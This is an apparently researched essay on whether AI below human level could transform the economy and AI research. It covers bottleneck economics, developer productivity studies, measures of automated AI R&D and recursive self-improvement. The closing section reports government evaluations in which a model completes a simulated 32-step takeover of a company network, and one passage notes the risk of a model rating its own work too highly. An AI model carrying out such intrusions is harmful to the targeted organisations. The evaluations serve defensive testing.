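Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, shows how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

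Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, k is how many times faster that part has become, and S is how many times faster the whole process is.

Suppose engineers need 100 hours to design a bridge, and AI can do the work that fills 90 of those hours. If AI does its part instantly, only the engineers' ten hours remain, and the design is ready ten times as fast. If AI is only ten times as fast as the engineers, its part takes nine hours, so the whole job takes 19 hours and goes 5.3 times as fast.

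| Share of the work AI does | Whole job if AI is ten times as fast as people | Whole job if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 5.3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
| 99% | 9.2 times as fast | 100 times as fast |

If AI is very fast, automating the first 90% of the work makes the job ten times as fast, and automating another 9% multiplies the speed by ten again. Much of the possible gain therefore comes only when machines can do nearly everything.

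Under the law, the human part takes as long as before, but in practice AI can lengthen it. If the engineers need another ten hours to check the AI's drawings, the gain falls from tenfold to fivefold. Extra staff can relieve some of the remaining limits but not others. A firm that hires more engineers can design more bridges at once, but its concrete takes just as long to harden.

### How easily one kind of work replaces another

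Amdahl's law describes a process with fixed steps, but an economy can change what it does. When software becomes cheap, for example, firms can use more of it and less of something else. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. A baker who runs out of butter can use margarine, so σ is high for those two. A second oven doesn't help a baker who has no flour, so σ is close to zero for ovens and flour.

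When σ is below 1, economists call the two things complements. If one becomes very plentiful, its share of total spending falls and output depends increasingly on the other. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe tasks with a low σ as weak links, because total output depends heavily on whichever task is in shortest supply. They calculate how much output would rise if machines could do some of the economy's tasks in unlimited quantities:

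G = (1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here c is the share of the economy's costs spent on those tasks, and G is the number by which total output is multiplied. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and G equals the limit in Amdahl's law. The table applies the formula to two cases that Jones and Tonetti consider, software and all cognitive work, and to 90% of the economy.

| Tasks with unlimited output | Share of costs | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
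|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.007 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | One third | 1.14 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of the economy | 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Two economists who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore disagree by a factor of hundreds about its effect on output. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which means unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth.

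That figure is low partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work contribute nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by nearly 50%. Some would find this hard because it takes time to retrain, for example from accountant to electrician.

### Growth models with weak links

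The formula compares two levels of output, but a transformation happens over time. In an influential 2019 paper, Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled AI as the latest stage of automation. They stressed that essential tasks that are hard to automate may limit growth, even when machines do everything else extremely well. Economists have long observed a similar effect, Baumol's cost disease. As machines make manufactured goods cheaper, services such as nursing take up a larger share of spending, and the slow improvement in those services holds back average productivity growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones also noted that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated production of both goods and ideas.

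Jones and Tonetti extended this work with data on the American economy. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the old tasks. The estimates depend on a weak measurement, since Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year. They call this step "heroic" and describe their numbers as preliminary.

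Jones and Tonetti then simulated two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as fast as they have in private business generally, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this version, incomes become infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. The model is no longer realistic at that point, but the result shows how strong the feedback is. If people must always do a few essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

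Some critics think even the faster simulation is too slow. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. The disagreement is therefore partly about AI as well as economics.

### Models with rapid growth from partial automation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built a model, *GATE* (2025), in which partial automation has much larger effects. In the model, investment pays for computing power and better algorithms, which determine how many tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Human and digital workers then produce the economy's output, and part of that output pays for more AI.

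In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho report that economic growth in the GATE model may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Tasks are complements in this model too, with a σ of about 0.6. Growth is fast mainly because investors can increase the number of digital workers far more quickly than a human population can grow.

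Potlogea and Ho also ran a more cautious version, which assumed that investors were unsure how much AI could automate, that developers captured only part of the value of their research, and that people who lost their tasks to AI did not take up others. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

Potlogea and Ho give several good reasons to doubt GATE's exact figures. They think its standard forecast of 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the amount committed to OpenAI's Stargate project. It leaves out the time companies need to adopt AI and does not treat robotics separately, although AI needs robots for manual work. Some AI researchers think the model is too conservative in other ways, because it does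 not allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly.

A high growth rate at 30% automation also does not show that 30% is enough for a transformation. Under the formula from Jones and Tonetti, with GATE's elasticity, unlimited output in 30% of the economy would raise total output by about 73% if nothing else changed. Growth of 20% a year would reach that limit in three years. Growth could last longer if workers changed jobs and investors built more machines, but it would eventually slow unless AI also took over more tasks. A transformation might therefore start while AI still lacked many abilities, but depend on AI gaining them later.

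The distinction between a burst of growth and a lasting change also applies to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute. Charles Jones, of the weak-links model, is one of its five authors. The paper again models tasks as complements, with a σ of 0.5, and assumes that AI affects only cognitive work. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. But output in 2030 is only 32% higher than it would be without AI. Although this scenario would be a severe shock, its increase in output is far smaller than that of the industrial revolution, which multiplied output many times over.

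Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. In the most modest one, AI raises output by only 1.6% by 2030. Their work does show that someone can believe in weak links and still think AI that does half of cognitive work could cause very fast growth for a few years.

Nobody knows the right value of σ for changes this large. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Barnett calculated that automating all the work people can do remotely would at least double the economy, and might multiply it by more than ten. He relied partly on data from the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people suddenly began working from home. *Comment on Barnett 2025* objects that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, so they reveal little about the others. Governments were also supporting output with large stimulus payments at the time.

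### What happened when developers used AI

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because developers took up AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers normally check before accepting.

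The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused the whole increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

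The true effect could be smaller. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. But they consider their results an upper bound for other companies, because this one put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. In code repositories the company started before 2022, the gain was about 12%, which could be due to chance.

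As developers wrote more code, checking it became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company responded by automating the checks:

- The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.
- The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
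- The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

Amdahl's law would predict a queue at the human step, and this partly happened. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. But the company also found a way around the queue, a possibility the law does not account for. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure could miss security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain in a few years.

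In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains further, from the first lines of code to the finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next.

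The gains from AI coding tools shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing software. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to independent agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as many finished versions. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, close to the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

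Demirer and colleagues also found that four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, had more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they don't cover software that companies write for themselves.

A single release can contain any number of improvements, so counting releases may understate how much developers achieved. The elasticity could also rise as companies reorganise. A firm that has just bought an AI tool still has its old review process, whereas the company He and colleagues studied rebuilt much of its own within a year. These results are therefore good evidence that people limit the gains at first, but weaker evidence that they always will.

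### Learning on the job

People may still be necessary because AI lacks certain abilities. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the most important of these is learning on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models for tasks such as tidying up transcripts, and rated their work five out of ten. A human editor who started at that level would improve by noticing what Patel and his audience liked, while a model would start from the same point every time.

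Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. Nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many separate tasks but could not work as employees. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) similarly argues that a model does all its work as if in its first hour on the job.

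The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but replied that models are usually held back by other weaknesses. In programming, they were failing at tasks that take a person three hours because they were bad at working independently or got confused. He also thought AI could make up for slow learning by practicing far more than any person could. If so, engineers could get the same result without reproducing the human ability to learn on the job, just as chess programs did without a grandmaster's intuition.

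Patel's description of the models is still broadly right, since most of them do not change with use after training. But his conclusion about their value now looks too pessimistic for software. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied were labeled as AI-written. However, software is the field where Patel expected written summaries to work best in place of memory, so this is not a strong test of his argument in other fields.

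A survey described in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, published in August 2026, covers a wider range of jobs. One in five American workers said that AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. This shows that AI can replace some human help without learning on the job, but not that it can replace the colleague, who may also know which customers complain and why the last project failed. Patel's test was whether an AI video editor would understand his channel after six months as well as a human editor would. He gave AI an even chance of learning this well in any white-collar job by 2032.

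Patel expects the value of AI to jump suddenly when that happens, because copies of a model could learn different jobs and combine what they had learned. Second Thoughts doubts that combining it would be easy. Training one copy as an accountant and another as a therapist might change them in incompatible ways, and developers would have to keep clients' secrets out of the combined model.

### How quickly AI can spread

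In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even AGI would not transform the economy quickly. Before an invention changes how people work, companies have to turn it into useful products, train staff and reorganise, and governments may have to change laws. This took decades for electricity, computers and the internet, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect the same for AI, because adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change.

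They add that some obstacles have nothing to do with ability. A medical researcher has to test treatments on people, and society should not let an AI run large medical experiments on its own, however capable it is. They also dispute that making scientific discoveries easier to make would greatly speed up progress, because they think the production of new findings is not what holds science back.

One reply is that AI can spread quickly through devices and programs people already have. A factory owner who wanted electric power had to rewire the building, but a software company can add AI to a word processor for every user in the next update. In a 2026 survey that He and colleagues cite, more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day, a few years after the first popular AI coding tools appeared.

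People can take months to get much out of a new tool, though. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output hardly changed when the chief technology officer announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and roughly doubled only after nine months of use. Nine months is still far less than several decades, but this was an enthusiastic software company that could change its own rules. A hospital or a court would find it much harder to change its rules.

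The historical comparison also depends on people always having to do the adapting. If AI can write the training manual, redesign the workflow and connect it to the old database, it can speed up its own adoption. But it still can't make a regulator decide sooner or persuade patients to trust it. AI may therefore spread quickly through offices but slowly where mistakes are dangerous or the law requires a person to take responsibility.

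### How much change bottlenecks would allow

The objection is very strong against anyone who expects unlimited growth from an AI with permanent gaps in its abilities. It is weaker against the claim that such an AI could be transformative, because even the industrial revolution was slow by the standards of these models. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that annual growth averaged less than 3% in that period. The growth was remarkable because it continued for decades.

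Suppose AI gradually comes to do 90% of the economy's work over 50 years, in unlimited quantities, and never learns to do the rest. If σ is 0.5, output rises tenfold, which is equivalent to an extra 4.7% of growth a year and easily a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution. If σ is 0.3, output rises only 2.7 times, about what ordinary growth of 2% a year would produce over the same period. That change would be large but much less dramatic.

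Both figures apply if the freed workers and machines stay idle. If all of them could move to the remaining 10% of the work, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be about 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold. How much people can ease the bottleneck therefore matters as much as how narrow it is. Millions of retrained workers could relieve a shortage of nurses, but they could not shorten a five-year drug trial.

Growth can continue without some of the work that AI fails to do. Restrepo (2025) calls such work "supplementary" and calls the work that growth depends on "bottleneck" work. For example, if machines were bad at live comedy and people kept performing it, the supply of steel and medicine would not suffer. AI would need to master comedy to be human-level, but not to be transformative. However, Restrepo's analysis assumes that AI can do all the bottleneck work, so it does not show that AI could be transformative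 if it couldn't do some of that work.

A tenfold gain in a single activity could also be transformative if the activity matters enough. Developing new sources of energy ten times as fast might change the world even if the rest of the economy carried on as before. But the gain would have to cover the whole process. If a new type of reactor takes two years to design and eight to test and build, an AI that designs it instantly saves only a fifth of the time. The feedback could be stronger in AI research itself, since much of that work takes place on computers.

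Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect AI to have transformative effects long before it is fully humanlike, because its abilities are uneven. They dispute the idea that those effects will arrive suddenly when AI passes some threshold.

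## Automating AI research before other work

The most discussed way AI could transform the world while still below human level is by automating AI research. A limited system would automate the research, the research would produce more capable systems, and those systems would transform science and the economy. The first system would only have to be good at the work people do inside an AI company. A missing ability would hold AI back for less time if the system could help build a successor that has it.

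### How the feedback works

Suppose researchers think a model would learn more if it saw the hardest examples last. Someone has to decide that the idea is worth trying. An engineer then writes code to reorder the examples, and the team compares two small models, one trained with the new order and one with the old. If the idea works, the company uses it in its next large model. That model may be better at writing code and running experiments, which would let the team test its next ideas faster.

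If AI took over every step of AI research, including the choice of ideas, it could design and develop its own successor. Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* calls this recursive self-improvement. The company says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

How far the feedback goes depends on how much of each improvement comes back as a further one. If a first gain of size g leads to another gain that is a fraction f as large, and so on, the total is:

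g / (1 − f)

Here f is the size of each gain as a fraction of the one before it. If the first gain is 10%, the total levels off at 20% when f is 0.5 and at 100% when f is 0.9. If f is 1 or more, each gain leads to another at least as large, and the process sustains itself until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. f rises as AI takes over more of the research and falls as the easy ideas run out. Even with f below 1, a company can still make fast progress, because its staff and its growing stock of computers keep producing new gains independently of earlier ones.

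### Why AI research might be automated early

Much AI research is easy to check. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a researcher can measure how long a training run takes. Developers can therefore let a model practise a huge number of times and reward only the successes. A model can't practise settling family disputes this way, because nobody can score the result in a few seconds.

Models also have plenty of material to learn from. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, and AI companies keep records of their experiments, including the ones that failed. These companies' staff are experts in the work they are trying to automate, so they can recognise a bad answer and show the model a better one.

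AI companies badly want to automate AI research because good researchers are scarce and a company that works faster can overtake its rivals. They can also start using a new tool the day it is ready.

Many human abilities, such as using one's hands or looking after a child, seem to matter little for AI research. Even long-term memory may matter less than in other jobs, since files already record the code and results.

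Other requirements are easier to overlook, such as noticing that a result is too good to be true, remembering why a similar idea failed, and deciding which of two teams gets the computers. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that large research projects contain a lot of "dark matter", meaning work that doesn't fit into any category of task. A system could do well on every item in a list of research tasks and still be unable to run a project.

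The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They expected automation over the next few years to be mainly in coding.

### Automated coders, PASTA and human-level AI

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, uses the term "automated coder" for an AI that can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI, so that the company could manage without any human coders. This is a stricter standard than writing most of the code. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, but engineers still set the goals and reviewed the results.

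An automated coder would be a long way from human-level AI, because people could still decide which experiments are worth doing. But to replace a whole programming staff, it would need to understand vague requests and maintain a large system for months, not just solve programming puzzles.

PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", is a much more demanding idea. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky defines it as AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many. He imagines some systems writing papers or designing manufacturing processes, others judging whether the work is original and correct, and "manager" systems allocating tasks among them.

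He argues that computers already contribute to innovation but cannot do everything it requires, so the number of human minds still limits its pace. PASTA would remove that limit. If PASTA systems were at least as good as people at finding cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, their ideas could lead to more systems, which would then produce more ideas.

Karnofsky says that PASTA might be narrower than AGI, but in a companion post, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he also calls human-level machine intelligence "a fairly similar idea". The two statements are compatible because PASTA, like the science condition in his 2016 definition, requires much of the human range of abilities but not all of it. The definition of PASTA also doesn't specify how much progress would have to speed up.

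The table compares these milestones with an intermediate one, an AI that can do every part of AI research but no other science.

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | What it could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the coding at a company that is trying to build AGI | Judgement about which research to do |
| Automated AI researcher | Every part of AI research, including the choice of ideas | The skills of other sciences and most other jobs |
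| PASTA | Everything people do to advance science and technology | Skills that matter only outside science and technology |
| Human-level AI | Everything people can do cognitively | No human cognitive ability |

If transformation requires PASTA, it will probably arrive at about the same time as human-level AI. The case for it arriving earlier is stronger if an automated AI researcher is enough to start it, and stronger still if an automated coder with human supervisors is enough.

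*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* grades AI systems by how much they speed up the labour of AI research, rather than by comparing them with humans. A "3x AI" triples the speed of that labour. The post uses a separate term for AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task they could do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. According to the post, it is hard to tell how much such an AI would accelerate research, because that depends on its price, its speed and how far researchers can divide the work. So knowing exactly how an AI compares with people would not settle how fast it could improve its successors.

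### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). The table shows the results for August, based on the definitions and figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The last two shares are derived from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

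| Level | What AI does | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involvement | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less than this, or nothing | Less than 10% |

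In February the share that Claude led was below 1%. The rise is striking, but "leads" overstates Claude's role at this level, since a person still gives the instruction and supervises the result.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on records such as the company's Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists. If Claude consistently rated itself too highly, the 26% figure would be wrong, but the increase from less than 1% would still be informative. A change in the rating model, or in how staff write about their work, could distort the increase as well.

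Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated how far current AI automates each one. A list like this could show whether humans keep doing the same few tasks year after year, which a single percentage would hide.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Like Claude at AL4, this system works on problems people choose.

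### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

Anthropic's results show a large difference between these two parts of research. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result does not imply that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

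A more open-ended project tested whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. On its scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

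To test judgement more directly, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while investigating a problem with Claude. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

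Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had made a mistake, so this does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's next step had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than the comparison with people.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to the whole research process. They gave agents research questions from unpublished work and asked the researchers who had done that work to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and researchers may be hard on work that departs from their own approach. Still, the outcome fits Anthropic's view that its models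 are strong at carrying out a well-specified experiment and much weaker at choosing goals.

Whether this weakness would stop the feedback depends on how much good judgement matters. Anthropic argues that great ideas in AI come years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also suggests that judgement may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire.

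Suppose one idea in 20 is useful. A team that tests 20 ideas a month finds one. If AI lets the team test 200 a month, it finds ten without getting better at choosing ideas. But if the team has only enough computing power for 40 tests, it finds two, and the best way to find more is to choose the 40 more carefully. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, which suggests that choosing well is becoming more valuable.

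### Whether AI progress has sped up

A company can automate a lot of its research without getting better models much sooner. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, modelled what the eightfold increase in code implies for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The discussion of his post includes a limiting case in which researchers spend half their time coding and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Instant coding would then let them complete twice as many projects, but they would also write only twice as much code. To write eight times as much, they would need to have spent seven-eighths of their time coding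 beforehand. More likely, they now write a lot of code they would once have skipped, such as tools for exploring an idea, in which case research has grown much less than the amount of code.

Surveys of staff are even harder to interpret. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. By October, users of the company's best internal model reported producing about 12 times as much, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for problems including its sample size and framing, and cited its own research showing that people estimate such gains badly. One person's gain in output is also not the same as the company's, because a colleague may still have to review the work or wait for a computer.

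Until November 2026, Anthropic held that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. In September, the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's data as showing flat performance on real research tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining.

The most detailed evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewing staff. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main findings:

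- On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.
- Taking all the evidence together, METR thought the true figure for well-specified tasks was about 2, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.
- Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

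METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it considers this number very uncertain too. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI raises this to 2 times. AI's own effect is therefore large, but slightly less than a doubling.

The estimate could be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which are also the ones AI learns fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also have to take much of the assessment on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying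 that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

Access to unreleased models explains part of the difference from earlier assessments. Zvi notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress has kept to its old pace, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared. The newer internal models make that argument much harder to defend. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July already met the company's early-warning threshold for research acceleration.

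Anthropic has since changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told American financial regulators that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure.

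This is all consistent with Cunningham and colleagues, because a company can double its pace while f is well below 1, as long as people and new computers keep supplying most of the ideas and experiments. METR saw no clear sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The evidence also comes from one company and mostly from tests. It is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research considerably without being able to replace researchers, but much weaker evidence that the process will soon continue without them.

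### The view that broad automation matters more

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that most of the value of AI will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not from automating research. Research accounts for only part of economic growth. A country also grows richer by building more machines and using existing inventions more widely. AI that drives lorries, keeps accounts and answers customers would raise output without discovering anything.

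They also doubt that AI could automate research completely while remaining poor at most other jobs. Researchers plan, negotiate, repair equipment and learn from colleagues. By the time AI could do all of this, it could probably also do much of what other workers do, and companies would already be using it widely.

The point about growth is persuasive for research in general but less so for AI research. A better general-purpose model can improve almost any work done on a computer, including the next round of research, while a better battery improves the things that use batteries. The average value of past research may therefore be a poor guide to the value of AI research.

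The point about breadth applies to complete automation, and partial automation seems to need much less breadth. Anthropic's models, under human direction, already help with nearly all of its research. In the survey Epoch AI described, only one in five American workers had used AI in place of some help from a colleague. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that AI companies are well ahead of most workplaces. AI could therefore speed up AI research before other work, even if most of its economic value comes later from ordinary work.

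*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts nearly the opposite order. It argues that combining people and AI will remain the better way to do AI research for some time, because so much of the work is hard to divide into tasks. Other jobs are easier to divide, so they could change faster.

### What each view implies for the order of events

If AI research is automated before other work, the economy might look much the same while models improve rapidly inside a few companies. If transformative AI is defined by its potential, it would arrive when a limited system made the later changes more or less inevitable, which might happen before human-level AI exists.

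If transformative AI is defined by its actual effects on the world, human-level AI could easily come first, because faster research can also supply the abilities that AI still lacks. Suppose human-level AI is ten years away at the current pace. If automated research then makes progress five times as fast, the wait falls to two years. Building factories and power stations and running drug trials would take longer than that, so human-level AI would probably exist before most of the transformation had happened. Transformative AI, defined this way, would come first only if the missing abilities were unusually hard to develop through research, or if the new systems could change the world very quickly without them.

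If broad automation comes first, the transformation builds up as AI automates one kind of work after another, and people can track it in employment and output figures. It could be well under way before AI masters the last few human abilities. But it would already require AI to have a large part of the range of human abilities, so AI would be much closer to human level when the transformation began than if a system limited to AI research had started it.

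## Dangerous abilities without human breadth

An economy depends on thousands of kinds of work, so the tasks an AI can't do may limit how much it increases growth. But an attacker needs only one weak point, and can choose a target that doesn't require the skills the AI lacks. AI with narrow abilities might therefore transform the world through harm before it does so through economic growth. The definition of transformative AI allows for this, because it concerns the size of a change and not whether the change is good.

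The table lists four areas where AI could do great damage.

| Area | Abilities that matter most | Human abilities AI could lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Finding flaws in software, carrying out many steps in order | Physical skills, understanding of other people |
| Persuasion | Writing quickly, producing relevant claims | Physical skills, planning over months |
| Biology | Scientific knowledge, spotting mistakes in an experiment | Physical skills, if a person does the laboratory work |
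| Surveillance and military use | Interpreting speech, text and images in bulk | Original ideas, conversation |

An AI with dangerous abilities but without human breadth could do serious but temporary damage. It could also permanently change one sector, as nuclear weapons changed war, or change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Evidence that AI can do temporary damage is not evidence that it can cause either of these larger changes.

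### Cyber operations

Hacking suits AI for some of the same reasons that AI research does. All the work takes place on computers, and it is usually easy to tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network for models to attack. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation,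 which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Small gains in reliability at each step make a model much more likely to complete a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the model's success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of attempts it completes, from three in ten to six in ten.

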